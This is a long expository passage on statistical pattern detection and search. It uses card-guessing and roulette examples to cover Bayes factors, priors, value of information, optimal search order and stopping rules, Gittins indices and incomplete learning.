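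Patterns that a player notices afterwards need the same treatment, even if the player tried only one. After 20 cards, anybody can write down a rule that reproduces all of them. If 14 of the cards were blue, that rule gives the sequence a probability of 1, about 200,000 times its probability under independent 70/30 draws. But there are more than a million such rules, one for every possible list of 20 colours, and the player would have found whichever one matched. Each rule gets less than a millionth of the prior, so it remains less likely than independent draws. Alternatively, the player can test the rule on new cards, without counting the ones that suggested it.

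Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. Somebody who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every card and stops at the first positive result will eventually get one even if the cards are independent. Ramdas and colleagues designed a test that avoids this. It divides the average probability of the cards under order-1 chains by their probability under the best-fitting independent draws. If the player rejects independence only when this ratio reaches 20, the chance of ever doing so wrongly is at most 5%, however long the game lasts and whatever the true share of blue.

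This guarantee makes the test slower. The test sets the independent hypothesis's share from the observed cards, so that hypothesis takes no penalty, while the chain takes a penalty of log₂ n bits. On the mildly streaky deck, the ratio reaches 20 after about 150 cards on average. A later paper, *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against independence. In its simulations of four Markov chains, the logarithm of the winnings followed the straight line its theory predicts.

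### How much the priors matter

Two players who see the same cards can reach different conclusions if they start from different priors. On the mildly streaky deck, a player whose prior odds against streaks are ten times longer needs about 45 more cards to reach even odds. A player who starts at 1 to 100 and one who starts at 1 to 10,000 will disagree for a while, but by 300 cards both will usually be nearly certain of the streaks. A player who gives streaks a prior of zero will never come to believe in them, however many cards they see.

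The prior over a hypothesis's parameters matters too. Under the uniform prior, a deck in which blue follows red 5% of the time is as plausible as one in which it does so 65% of the time. A player who expects both chances to lie within about ten points of 70% could instead use a Beta prior with α = 14 and β = 6. With this prior for both hypotheses, the Bayes factor after the typical 100 cards falls from 48 to 26. The difference is less than one bit, or the evidence from about a dozen cards.

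Strelioff and colleagues tested two priors over the order. In one of their examples, a red card never follows a red card, so the true order is 1. When they gave orders 1 to 4 equal priors, the comparison sometimes favoured too high an order in samples of about 100 symbols or fewer. A prior that shrank exponentially with the number of parameters prevented this, but required more data before the comparison could favour a higher order. They considered the equal priors good enough.

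These examples suggest that the choice of prior matters most when the player has little data or the pattern is weak, which is also when players are most tempted to see what they expected. Reporting the Bayes factor separately lets others apply their own prior odds, although the Bayes factor still depends on the prior over the parameters.

### When the true structure is not on the list

Model comparison can only rank the hypotheses the player supplies, so a player who considers only low-order Markov chains will miss the rule behind the pi deck.

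Ramdas and colleagues give an example of a perfectly regular deck that an order-1 test misses. The cards alternate between two blues and two reds. Each colour is followed equally often by blue and by red, so the tallies look exactly like those of a fair coin. The evidence for order 1 shrinks towards zero as the player sees more cards, whereas an order-2 test would find the pattern almost immediately.

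Adding higher orders doesn't always help. In the "even process" that Strelioff and colleagues studied, the blue cards between two reds always come in blocks of even length. A player who tracks whether the current block is odd or even can predict the next card as well as anyone can. But no Markov chain of finite order can represent the process, because a block can be longer than any fixed memory. When the researchers compared orders 1 to 4, higher orders did better as the data grew, and even orders did better than odd ones. Chains up to order 6 still overestimated the randomness, and it took an order of about 10 to come close to the true figure.

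In this failure, the preferred order was a useful clue. If it keeps rising as more cards arrive, either the pattern has a very long memory or the player is considering the wrong kind of hypothesis. A player who tests only order 1 on the two-blue, two-red deck gets no such warning.

Deora and colleagues found a similar limit in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains of orders 1 and 3. Given a new sequence, the networks identified which order had produced it and predicted accordingly, much as Bayesian comparison would. On sequences of order 4, which had not appeared in training, a network made predictions as if the order were 3. Because a network trained only on order 3 had seen no simpler chains, it kept using the last three symbols on order-1 sequences, where the last one would have been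 enough.

No list of hypotheses can cover every possible pattern. Ramdas and colleagues point out that if the first coin in a sequence has different odds from all the rest, no test can reliably detect it, because that coin is flipped only once. They restrict their test to Markov chains for this reason. A player who wants to detect changes in the odds partway through the game needs other hypotheses that allow for them.

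### What a failed search is worth

A player who has tried many patterns without success will tend to think that the cards are random. How far the failures justify this belief depends on how likely the tests were to find a pattern if there was one. Suppose a test would find a pattern with probability w if there is one, and would falsely report one with probability f if there isn't. A failure then multiplies the odds of a pattern by (1 − w) / (1 − f). If w is no larger than f, the failure is not evidence for noise.

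For example, suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the deck has a pattern. The player's list covers 60% of the plausible patterns, and the tests would find 90% of those, so w = 0.54. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a failed search lowers the probability of a pattern from 30% to about 17%. More cards could make the tests almost perfect for the patterns on the list, but a failed search would still leave the probability at about 15%, because 40% of the plausible patterns would remain untested. Testing for a different kind of pattern could lower the figure much further, whereas trying ten more variations on the same idea would change it very little.

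The number of cards matters in the same way. Over 30 cards, the mildly streaky deck produces about 2.3 bits of evidence on average, which is less than the 2.5-bit penalty for the extra parameter. A player who looks for streaks in 30 cards and finds none has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the deck has mild ones. The original streaky deck would have produced about 11 bits over the same 30 cards, so finding none is good evidence against strong streaks.

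## What a pattern is worth and when to stop looking

No finite run of cards can prove that the deck is random, so a failed search never brings the probability of a pattern down to zero. Finding a pattern would earn the player money, and one more test costs very little. The player therefore seems to have a reason to search forever.

Another test is worth running only if its chance of success, multiplied by the gain from success, exceeds the value of the resources it uses. Each failure lowers that chance without reducing the resources the next test needs. Some patterns bring no gain even when found.

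### A pattern has to change a bet

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation rather than before it. An observation has zero value if the player would make the same choice whatever it showed.

In the mildly streaky deck, a player who has just seen a blue card predicts blue whether or not they know about the streaks. After a red card, the next card is red 53% of the time and blue 47%, so a player who knows about the streaks switches to red and gains 6.7 percentage points of accuracy on those cards. Only 30% of cards follow a red one, so the gain is 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.02 correct predictions per card, which raises overall accuracy from 70% to 72%. That is worth a tenth of a cent per card, or $1 over a thousand cards.

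Now suppose the streaks are weaker still, so that blue follows blue 3/4 of the time and follows red 7/12 of the time. In the long run the deck is again 70% blue. The pattern is real, and a player who gave it prior odds of 1 to 100 would typically reach even odds after about 500 cards. Each card provides 0.019 bits of evidence on average, so it takes roughly 350 cards to overcome the prior, and the other 150 or so offset the penalty for the chain's extra parameter. But blue is the better guess after either colour, so a player who knows the pattern makes the same bets as one who doesn't.

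| Pattern | Evidence per card, in bits | Extra correct predictions per card | Worth over 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven blues and three reds, repeated | 0.88 | 0.30 | $15 |
| Strong streaks (red follows red 80% of the time) | 0.37 | 0.18 | $9 |
| Mild streaks (53%) | 0.077 | 0.02 | $1 |
| Slight streaks (42%) | 0.019 | 0 | Nothing |

The gain from any pattern in a mostly blue deck comes only from situations where red is likelier than blue. It equals the share of cards that fall in those situations, multiplied by the average lead of red over blue there. But any departure from 70% blue adds evidence of a pattern, even where blue is still likelier.

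A pattern's worth also depends on the bets. Suppose a correct guess of red paid a dime and a correct guess of blue still paid a nickel. Always guessing blue would earn an average of 3.5 cents per card, and always guessing red would earn 3 cents. With the slight streaks, though, guessing red after a red card would earn an average of 10 × 5/12, or about 4.2 cents, while guessing blue would earn only 2.9. Guessing red after each red card and blue otherwise would earn $3.75 more over a thousand cards than always guessing blue, so the pattern would now have value where it had none before.

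### The gain from a rule and the loss from looking for one

The best argument for searching is that a player can gain more by finding a rule than they lose by looking for one that doesn't exist, as Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) point out alongside their simulation of evolving artificial animals in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*. Let p be the share of the more common colour. A player who always guesses that colour is right with probability p, so finding a perfect rule adds 1 − p correct predictions per card. A player who matches probabilities while looking for a rule that doesn't exist loses (1 − p)(2p − 1) per card. This loss is the gain multiplied by 2p − 1, so it is smaller than the gain whenever the deck contains any cards of the rarer colour. With p = 2/3, the share in their simulations, finding a rule adds a third of a correct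 prediction per card and matching loses a ninth.

How probable must a pattern be to justify the search? If q is its probability, the search breaks even when

q × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × (1 − p)(2p − 1), so q = (2p − 1) / 2p

| Share of the common colour | Gain from a perfect rule | Loss from matching | Break-even probability of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 17% |
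| 70% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 44% |

On an evenly mixed deck, all guesses are equally good, so the player loses nothing by using them to look for a pattern. On the 70% deck, the break-even probability of a pattern is 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.286. A player who thinks a pattern is less likely than that should guess blue.

That figure assumes that the player sees the rule as soon as the search begins and that the rule predicts every card, which makes searching look better than it is. A rule that exploited strong streaks would gain 0.18 per card, and the break-even probability would rise to 40%. For mild streaks it would be 86%. But the calculation also assumes that a player who finds no rule keeps matching for the rest of the game, which makes searching look worse, since he or she could give up. Feher da Silva and Baldo ask when one should stop looking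 but leave the question open.

### A test that ends

Suppose 1,000 cards remain and the player sets aside 50 of them for a test. During the test the player guesses as a matcher does, which loses 0.12 correct predictions per card on average, or 6 in all. If there is a perfect rule, the test finds it 80% of the time, and the player then gains 0.3 correct predictions on each of the last 950 cards. If q is the probability that a perfect rule exists, the expected gain is q × 0.8 × 950 × 0.3 = 228q. The test is worth running if 228q exceeds 6, which requires q to be above 2.6%, less than a tenth of the earlier threshold.

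In general, with N cards left, a test of n cards that costs c per card, a chance d of finding the pattern if it is there, and a gain of g per card afterwards, the test repays its cost when

q > n × c / (d × g × (N − n))

A low threshold can justify a first test without justifying a second. If the player starts with a 2.6% probability of a pattern and the test fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.2, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. The next test would be worthwhile only at 2.8% or more, because fewer cards remain. To reach that level after one failure, a player must start at 12.5% or more. Someone who started at 50% would be at 17% after one failure, 4% after two and 0.8% after three, and should stop after the third.

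False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose that on a deck with no pattern the test finds a spurious rule 5% of the time, and that betting on this rule loses as much as matching does. If the player never rechecks the rule, the expected loss is 0.05 × 950 × 0.12 = 5.7 predictions, almost as much as the test itself loses, and the threshold rises from 2.6% to 5%. If the player drops a rule after 50 cards of poor results, the threshold is about 2.8%.

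This reasoning assumes that each test has an independent 80% chance of finding a real pattern. If the true pattern is outside the player's hypothesis class, repeating the test can't find it, so the possibility of such a pattern doesn't strengthen the case for repeating the test.

### How long the game lasts and what thinking costs

The more cards are left, the less likely a pattern has to be for the same 50-card test to be worthwhile. With 100 cards left, the probability must be at least 50%, and with 10,000 left, 0.25% is enough. With 75 left, the test isn't worthwhile even if a pattern certainly exists, because the last 25 cards could only make up for the 6 correct predictions lost during the test.

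This is where the argument for endless search is strongest, because as the game gets longer the threshold shrinks towards zero. But the odds of a pattern shrink fivefold with every failure, so the number of tests worth running grows only with the logarithm of the number of cards. For a player who starts at 50%:

| Cards left | Tests worth running if all fail | Cards spent on tests |
|---|---|---|
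| 1,000 | 3 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 350 |

A game a thousand times longer justifies only four more tests. A player who gives up after 350 cards of a million-card game has not quit too early.

Discounting, which means valuing later rewards less than earlier ones, has the same effect as shortening the game, and so does a risk that the game will stop. If there is a 1% chance of the game ending after each card, the test is worthwhile only if a pattern is at least 33% likely. If the chance is 0.1%, the threshold is 2.6%, about the same as with 1,000 cards left for certain. The threshold reaches zero only if the game never ends and the player doesn't discount, or if testing sacrifices no reward.

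A player who looks for patterns while saying blue on every card gives up only attention. If the player values not having to concentrate at 0.2 cents a card, looking for patterns over 50 cards costs 10 cents, and the threshold falls from 2.6% to 0.9%.

Using a rule can also take attention after the player has found it. Using mild streaks adds 0.1 cents per card, so someone who would pay 0.2 cents per card to stop keeping track of the previous colour should ignore the streaks, even if certain that they exist.

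Computing also costs money, so even a very cheap test can cost more than it is worth. If a strong generator with a hidden 128-bit seed deals the cards, trying a single seed is about as cheap as a test can be, but the seed has only about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of being right. With a prize of $15, one attempt is worth roughly 4 × 10⁻³⁸ dollars, which is less than it costs to run on any computer. With the weak generator that had only a hundred seeds, an attempt would be worth up to 15 cents.

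### Which pattern to test first

A player usually has several patterns in mind. Search theory studies the same problem as a search for an object hidden in one of several boxes. Box i holds the object with probability pᵢ. Looking inside costs cᵢ and, if the object is there, finds it with probability αᵢ. The best strategy is to search the box with the highest αᵢpᵢ/cᵢ, the chance of success per unit of cost, and recalculate after each failure. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, credits David Blackwell with proving that this minimises the expected cost of finding the object.

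To see why, compare searching box 1 and then box 2 with the reverse order. Starting with box 1 costs c₁, plus c₂ if the first search fails, so the expected cost is c₁ + (1 − α₁p₁)c₂. The reverse order has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − α₂p₂)c₁. Both orders leave the searcher in the same position if both searches fail. Starting with box 1 therefore has the lower expected cost when α₁p₁c₂ > α₂p₂c₁, or equivalently when α₁p₁/c₁ > α₂p₂/c₂.

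Ross let the searcher give up and added a reward R for finding the object. If the reward is the same in every box, the best policy at each point is either to search the box with the highest αᵢpᵢ/cᵢ or to stop. Chew had proved this in 1967 for searches that all cost the same, in a version where the object might be somewhere no search can reach. That version fits the card player best, because the unreachable place can represent a random deck or a pattern the player will never think of.

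Say the player considers four kinds of rule, each of which would predict every card and so be worth about $15 over a thousand cards. The player's guesses about them might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance the test finds it if true | Cost of the test | Chance of success per cent spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short repeating cycle | 4% | 90% | 10 cents | 0.36% |
| Weak generator with a hundred seeds | 2% | 100% | 25 cents | 0.08% |
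| Rule based on the last 14 cards | 6% | 50% | $2 | 0.015% |
| Digits of pi | 0.1% | 50% | 5 cents | 0.01% |
| None of these | 87.9% | – | – | – |

With a prize of 1,500 cents, a single test repays its cost on average if its chance of success is above 1/1,500, or 0.067%, for each cent spent. The player tests for a short cycle first. If that fails, the probability of a short cycle drops from 4% to about 0.4%, and every other hypothesis becomes slightly more likely, including the hypothesis that there is no pattern. The player then tests for the weak generator, with an expected profit of about 6 cents. If that fails too, no remaining test or series of tests is worth its cost.

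The player then stops, although there is still about a 7% chance that one of the four rules is true. Most of that 7% is the chance that the 14-card rule is true. That rule was the most probable of the four from the start, but the player never tests it because testing it costs so much.

It is not always safe to stop as soon as no single test repays its cost. Ross proved that one should never stop while a single search repays its cost, but gave an example where it is worth continuing even though no single search does. An object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 or box 2 with probability 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. If the object is in the box searched, the search always finds it in box 1 but finds it only 65% of the time in box 2. A single search brings in 40 on average from box 1 and 39 from box 2, less than the 50 it costs. No plan of two searches covers its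 costs either. But searching box 1 and then, if necessary, box 2 up to twice earns 2.15 on average after costs.

The plan works because a failure in box 1 proves that the object is in box 2, where each further search brings in 65. This depends on the object being in one of the boxes. If there were a 20% chance that it was in neither, and the other two probabilities were scaled down to match, the best plan would be not to search. So for a player who mostly expects a random deck, a failed test raises the probability of randomness more than that of any rival pattern, and looking one test ahead is usually good enough. According to *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, the best order of search is known when the object may be unreachable, but the best time to stop is known only under a limit on the penalty for giving up.

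### When the prizes differ

Patterns also differ in how much they are worth. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models this case with boxes that each hold an unknown prize. The searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps only the best prize found. Each box has a reservation price, the sure prize that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize found is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

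If a box costs c to open and holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price z solves z = −c + pR + (1 − p)z, which gives z = R − c/p. When all the prizes are equal, this ranks the boxes by p/c, as in the search for a hidden object. When they are unequal, it favours large but unlikely prizes. Suppose a test for a short cycle has a 4% chance of finding $15, a test for strong streaks has a 10% chance of finding $9, and each costs 10 cents. The streak test has the higher expected profit, 80 cents to 50. But the cycle test has a reservation price of $12.50 and the streak test only $8, so the player should look for the cycle first. A player who finds the cycle can skip the streak test, but one who finds the streaks would still want to look for the cycle.

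Weitzman gives the example of a company choosing between two research projects. One costs 15, takes one period and is sure to save at least 55. The other costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the safe project alone is worth 55.5 and the risky one alone 19.7, but the company does slightly better by starting with the risky one (56.3) than with the safe one (55.9). A higher interest rate or a longer delay lowers a project's reservation price, so impatient searchers have less reason to try slow projects.

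Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't extend easily. It assumes that the prizes are independent and that there is time to open every box, and neither is quite true of patterns in one deck. He thinks a box whose contents are correlated with those of others plausibly deserves to be opened earlier, because it also gives information about them. For a card player, this favours broad tests. Comparing the colours that follow red with those that follow blue, for example, gives evidence about streaks of every strength. The rule also forbids taking a box unopened, but a player can bet on an untested hunch. *Pandoras box* drops that restriction and finds that the simple ranking no longer holds in general.

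### The biased roulette wheel

Roulette shares the features of the card task but is played for real money. An American wheel has 38 pockets, and a $1 bet on a single number returns $36 if it wins. On a fair wheel the gambler therefore gets back 36/38 of the stake on average, a loss of about 5.3%, and no betting system changes this. But a worn or badly made wheel may favour a pocket, and one that comes up once in 30 spins returns 36/30 of the stake on average, a profit of 20%.

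A bet on a roulette number is profitable only if the number comes up more than once in 36 spins on average, so a wheel can be biased and still not be worth playing. In the chapter *The Three Degrees of Ignorance* of his book on gambling, Kucharski (2016) describes how the statistician Allan Wilson recorded one wheel around the clock for four weeks in 1948. The wheel was clearly not random, but Wilson couldn't tell whether to bet on it. He published his data and challenged readers to say on what basis one should play a number. About 35 years later, the mathematician Stewart Ethier answered that the gambler should test whether some number is favourable, not whether the wheel is random. The most common number in Wilson's data was 19, and Ethier found no evidence that betting on it would make money.

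Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a 38-pocket roulette wheel has one pocket that comes up once in 30 spins on average, but has no idea which. Each pocket then starts with a 1 in 3,800 probability of being the favoured one, and the gambler needs about 11.9 bits of evidence to bring one of them to even odds. If the favoured pocket is real, an average spin supplies (1/30) × log₂(38/30) + (29/30) × log₂((29/30)/(37/38)) = 0.00128 bits, so collecting 11.9 bits takes roughly 9,300 spins.

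The gambler should start betting before the odds reach even, because a bet on average gains 20% if the pocket is favoured and loses 5.3% if it isn't. The bet therefore breaks even when the probability that the pocket is favoured is 21%. The gambler would reach that probability after watching about 7,800 spins, and odds of 100 to 1 after about 14,500.

On a fair wheel, the number that has come up most often is no better a bet than any other. In 9,300 spins, each pocket comes up 245 times on average, but the most frequent of the 38 will typically come up about 278 times, or once in 33 spins. That looks like a profit of 7% or 8%, but a gambler who then bets on it can expect to lose 5.3% of the money bet.

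Croupiers spin a wheel 30 to 90 times an hour, according to *Rational Roulette* (Downton, 1982). The data in *The Roulette Wheel* (Pfeifer, 2008) include 904 spins from 18 hours of play in a Nevada casino, or about 50 an hour. At that pace, 9,300 spins take 186 hours. Suppose the gambler's time is worth $20 an hour and he plans to bet $10 a spin. Watching costs him $3,720. A favoured pocket would earn $100 an hour, but if there is a 1% chance that the wheel has one, the expected profit is $1 for each hour of later play. Even if watching always showed whether the wheel had a favoured pocket, it would pay only if he meant to play for more than 3,720 hours.

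A better prior changes the result a lot. Albert Hibbs and Roy Walford, two students who went to Reno in 1947 to watch roulette wheels, found some bias in one wheel in four, and Kucharski reports that they won enough to buy a yacht and sail the Caribbean for a year. If a quarter of wheels had a pocket as good as the one described here, the gambler would need about 5,300 spins to reach even odds. These would cost about $2,100, which the gambler would recover in about 85 hours of play. Hibbs and Walford presumably did not know the proportion before they went, and there are fewer stories about gamblers who tried the same thing and found nothing.

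A gambler can also profit from a large enough bias without ever identifying it. Downton studied roulette systems that divide the numbers into groups and always bet on the group that won last, much like guessing that the next card will match the colour of the last one. With groups of six numbers, one group has to be about six percentage points more likely than on a fair wheel for the system to break even. Knowing which group is favoured lowers that threshold to half a point.

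Some hypotheses call for data that supply far more evidence per spin than others. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) built a simple model of how the ball and wheel move. They timed both as they passed a fixed point and predicted which half of the wheel the ball would land in. Live Science's *Physics Knowledge Can Tilt the Odds of Roulette* reports that they were right in 13 of 22 trials. Guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the trials alone are weak evidence that the method works. But if 13 in 22 were the true rate, each spin would yield about 0.024 bits of evidence, nearly 20 times as much as counting pockets, and a gambler who first gave the method a 1 in 100 chance of working could reach even odds in under 300 spins.

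A pattern in recorded results can also be real and have nothing to do with the wheel. In the 1890s the statistician Karl Pearson analysed some 16,000 Monte Carlo results published in the newspaper *Le Monaco*. Runs of two or three of the same colour were far too rare, and he concluded that roulette was not a game of chance. Kucharski explains that the newspaper's reporters had found it easier to make the numbers up than to watch the tables. Pearson's pattern came from how the reporters invented numbers, so it was no use for betting on roulette.

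### Patterns that other people are looking for

Biased wheels gradually disappeared after Hibbs and Walford's success. Someone who loses money because others exploit a pattern has a reason to remove it. When many people look for the same pattern, they also compete for the profit.

Suppose the first streaky deck is worth $9 in total, everyone who finds the streaks shares the $9 equally, and searching costs each person $1. A lone searcher makes $8. With three searchers, each makes $2. With nine, each breaks even, because together they have spent $9 to win $9. But if everyone anticipates this and nobody searches, anyone could make $8 by searching alone.

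Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, make this argument about financial markets. In their model, part of the return on a risky asset is noise, and traders can learn the rest by paying a fee. Traders who pay buy when the asset is cheap and sell when it is expensive, which moves the price towards the asset's true worth and lets others infer some of the information from the price for free. As more traders pay, each gains less from it, until traders do equally well whether or not they pay. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay slightly wrong because otherwise nobody would have a reason to correct them.

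In the model, if the learnable part of the return varies as much as the noise does, the share of the learnable part that the price fails to reveal is e²ᵃᶜ − 1, where c is the fee for information and a measures the traders' dislike of risk. With ac = 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the learnable part. If the fee doubles, it reveals 78%, which leaves more for those willing to pay. A searcher in such a market should expect the easy patterns to be gone and the remaining ones to pay roughly what they cost an ordinary trader to find. Someone who can search more cheaply than the others still has a reason to search.

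Rivals also leave less time to search. Simulations in *Rivals in the dark* (2014) indicate that it is best to search very little when competitors are likely to choose quickly or when nobody knows how long they will take. In the accompanying experiment, people searched much less when they had competitors.

Competition can make probability matching the best strategy on a deck with no pattern. Suppose two players split the prize when both guess correctly, and the opponent says blue as often as the first player does, but independently on each card. If the first player says blue with probability x on the 70% deck, their expected share of the prize per card is 0.15 + 0.7x − 0.5x², which is highest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.395. Always saying blue yields only 0.35, because the opponent does the same and they split every win. Against an opponent who guesses at random, always saying blue is best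 again.

Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, ran experiments of this kind with a computerised opponent. Matching was the best strategy when the opponent imitated participants' choices with some randomness, and maximizing was best when it did not respond to them. Participants ended up close to the better strategy in each condition, whether or not the researchers had told them the odds.

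## When a test costs reward and when it does not

In most of the calculations so far, the player lost correct predictions by testing hunches with real bets. Yudkowsky argues in *Lawful Uncertainty* that a card player never needs to do this. A player who suspects a pattern can note privately that the next card should be red, bet on blue anyway, and see which colour comes up. If the private guesses keep coming true, the player can start betting on them. Yudkowsky therefore blames players for betting on a hypothesis when the bet gathers no information and hundreds of their earlier hypotheses have already failed. He doesn't blame them for inventing hypotheses, since they can't know that the sequence is unpredictable.

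### Testing without betting

Suppose a player suspects that every tenth card is red, and puts the odds of this at 1 to 100 against independent draws with a 30% chance of red. The player watches each tenth card while still betting blue on it. Each red multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, so after three reds in a row they are 37 to 100, a probability of 27%. The next tenth card is then red with probability 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.3 = 49%, so blue is still the better bet. After a fourth red, the probability that the next tenth card is red rises to 69%, and the player should switch.

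A player who bet red on these cards from the start would see the same cards and learn the same amount. If the hunch is right, the early bets win four extra nickels, but the chance of that is only 1 in 101, so they add 0.2 cents on average. If it is wrong, the player places an average of 1.4 unfavorable bets on those four cards, stopping when a blue card refutes the hunch. Allowing for the odds, these bets cost an average of 2.8 cents.

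The general argument uses the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a choice into what it pays now and what it makes possible later:

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ × E V(b′) ]

Here b is the player's current belief, r(b, a) is the expected payment for guess a, γ is the chance that the game goes on, and b′ is the belief after the next card. In the card task, b′ depends on the card and not on the guess, so the second term is the same for blue and red. The player can ignore it and choose the guess with the higher expected payment now.

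Testing hunches without betting on them requires full feedback, cards that don't depend on the bets, and enough attention to keep a private record. Attention is the least demanding of these. A hunch about every tenth card takes almost none, but a player with a hunch about every card has to keep both the guess and the bet in mind. If the cards came at one a second, many players could manage only one answer per card, which would have to serve as both bet and test. Even at a slower pace, a matcher loses only 0.6 cents per card on average, so a player who would pay more than that to avoid keeping a separate record does better to bet on the hunches.

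### When the agent sees only what it chose

A private guess is useless without an outcome to check it against. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of someone who throws a ball at one of two targets to find out which is easier to hit. Missing the left target teaches the thrower little about the right one, so the thrower has to aim at the right target to learn about it, even if the left one looks easier.

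The card task becomes a problem of this kind if there are two decks and the player sees only the card they draw. Suppose each draw from the first deck pays a nickel with a known probability of 70%. The second deck pays a nickel with a fixed but unknown probability, and the player treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The player therefore expects the second deck to pay on 50% of draws, so each draw from it gives up an average of 0.2 nickels compared with the first deck.

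Suppose the player draws ten cards from the second deck and then settles on whichever deck looks better. The test costs two nickels on average. The second deck looks better only if at least eight of the ten draws paid, which has a probability of 3 in 11. The estimated chance that a later draw pays is then 75% if eight paid, 83% if nine did, and 92% if all ten did. On average, being able to switch adds 0.036 nickels to each later draw, so the test is worthwhile if more than 55 draws follow it. In a game of 1,000 draws, testing earns an average of 34 nickels ($1.70) more than staying with the first deck.

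A player who sees five failures in a row should stop early, so a fixed test of ten draws, though simple, is not the best plan. The best plan uses the Gittins index. The index of an uncertain option is the sure payment per draw that would leave the player indifferent between taking that payment for the rest of the game and drawing from the option at least once more, with the right to switch to the sure payment later. Gittins proved that when the options are independent and rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the player should always draw from the option with the highest index. The player can value each option separately because their belief about it doesn't change while they draw from the others. Weitzman's reservation price is the equivalent index for boxes that a searcher opens only once.

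For an option that either pays 1 or nothing, let α be one more than the number of wins so far and β one more than the number of losses. The index is the λ that makes the two terms in the brackets equal:

V(α, β) = max { λ / (1 − γ), [α + γ(αV(α + 1, β) + βV(α, β + 1))] / (α + β) }

The first term is the value of taking the sure payment from now on, and the second is the value of another draw. The index of an untried deck is higher than its expected payment of 0.50, and the gap grows with the expected length of the game.

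| Chance that the game ends after each draw | Index of an untried deck | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

### Stopping for good on the wrong option

The table shows how a player who reasons without error can settle on the worse deck. With a 10% chance of the game ending after each draw, the untried second deck has an index of 0.703, slightly above the first deck's known value of 0.70, so the player starts with the second deck. If the first draw fails, the second deck's index drops to 0.50 and the player switches to the first deck. Draws from the first deck give no information about the second, so the player never returns to it.

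After that one failure, there is still a 9% chance that the second deck is the better one. If it pays on 80% of draws, the player abandons it after the first draw 20% of the time. Another 16% of the time, the first draw pays and the second fails, which lowers the index to 0.63 and makes the player leave. So 36% of players who reason perfectly will give up the better deck by the second draw, and they will stay wrong about it for the rest of the game.

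Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who chooses among a limited number of prices and sees demand only at the price charged can follow the optimal policy and still never learn which price is best. Later work extended the result to more general sets of options.

The policy is optimal on average across all the decks the player thought possible at the start, many of which pay less than 70%. A player who insisted on finding out whether the new deck was better would lose more on the bad decks than they gained on the few good ones. Incomplete learning is also less common among patient players. With a 1% chance of the game ending, one early failure leaves the two decks almost equally attractive, and the player switches back only after a second failure. An 80% deck begins with two failures only 4% of the time. A player who cares equally about all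 future draws in an endless game should never abandon an option completely, and the algorithms designed for that case return to it at ever longer intervals.

### Learning whether exploration is needed

Partial feedback doesn't always require exploration. In Acuña and Schrater's other example, a tennis player serves to an opponent who has to guess left or right before the ball is struck. If a serve to the left fails because the opponent went left, a serve to the right would probably have worked. The server sees the result of only one serve but can infer the result of the other, which amounts to full feedback.

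But a newcomer doesn't know whether the options are linked in this way. Acuña and Schrater asked whether people could learn this by playing. Sixteen volunteers played 32 gambling tasks, each with two slot machines. A machine paid 100 points or nothing, with a probability that stayed fixed within a task. Each task could end after any pull and lasted 48 pulls on average. The tasks came in two blocks of 16, presented as two game rooms with machines of different colours. The machines were independent in one room and coupled in the other, so that whenever one coupled machine would have paid, the other would not. Nobody told the volunteers about this difference. The screen showed the number of pulls, the total winnings and the average per pull for each machine, and the experimenters paid people according to their points. The volunteers made 33,904 choices in total.

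The researchers compared these choices with those of a Bayesian agent that starts out unsure whether a room is coupled. Let s₁ and f₁ be the wins and losses on the first machine and s₂ and f₂ those on the second. With uniform priors, the evidence for independent machines is the product of two Beta-binomial terms, B(1 + s₁, 1 + f₁) × B(1 + s₂, 1 + f₂). The evidence for coupling is a single term, B(1 + s₁ + f₂, 1 + f₁ + s₂), because a loss on one machine counts as a win on the other.

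Suppose the agent has pulled each machine ten times. If one machine paid eight times and the other twice, the evidence favours coupling by 2.4 to 1. If both paid eight times, it favours independence by 16 to 1, since coupled machines can't both have high payoff rates. The agent detects an independent room faster than a coupled one because two independent machines can happen to have payoff rates that add up to one. Evidence for noise accumulates slowly for much the same reason. The agent keeps its belief about the room from one task to the next and relearns only the payoff rates.

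An agent's belief about coupling controls how much it explores. In an example from the conference version of their study, Acuña and Schrater consider a first machine that has paid on its only pull and a second that has paid on five pulls out of six. An agent sure that the machines are independent expects payoffs of 67% and 75%, but it pulls the first machine because it has tried it only once. An agent sure that they are coupled counts a win on one machine as a loss on the other, and a loss as a win. It therefore expects 33% and 67%, and pulls the second. A 4% belief in coupling is enough to make the agent switch from the first machine to the second. With two losses on the second machine, the agent needs a belief of about 24% to switch, and with three, about 50%.

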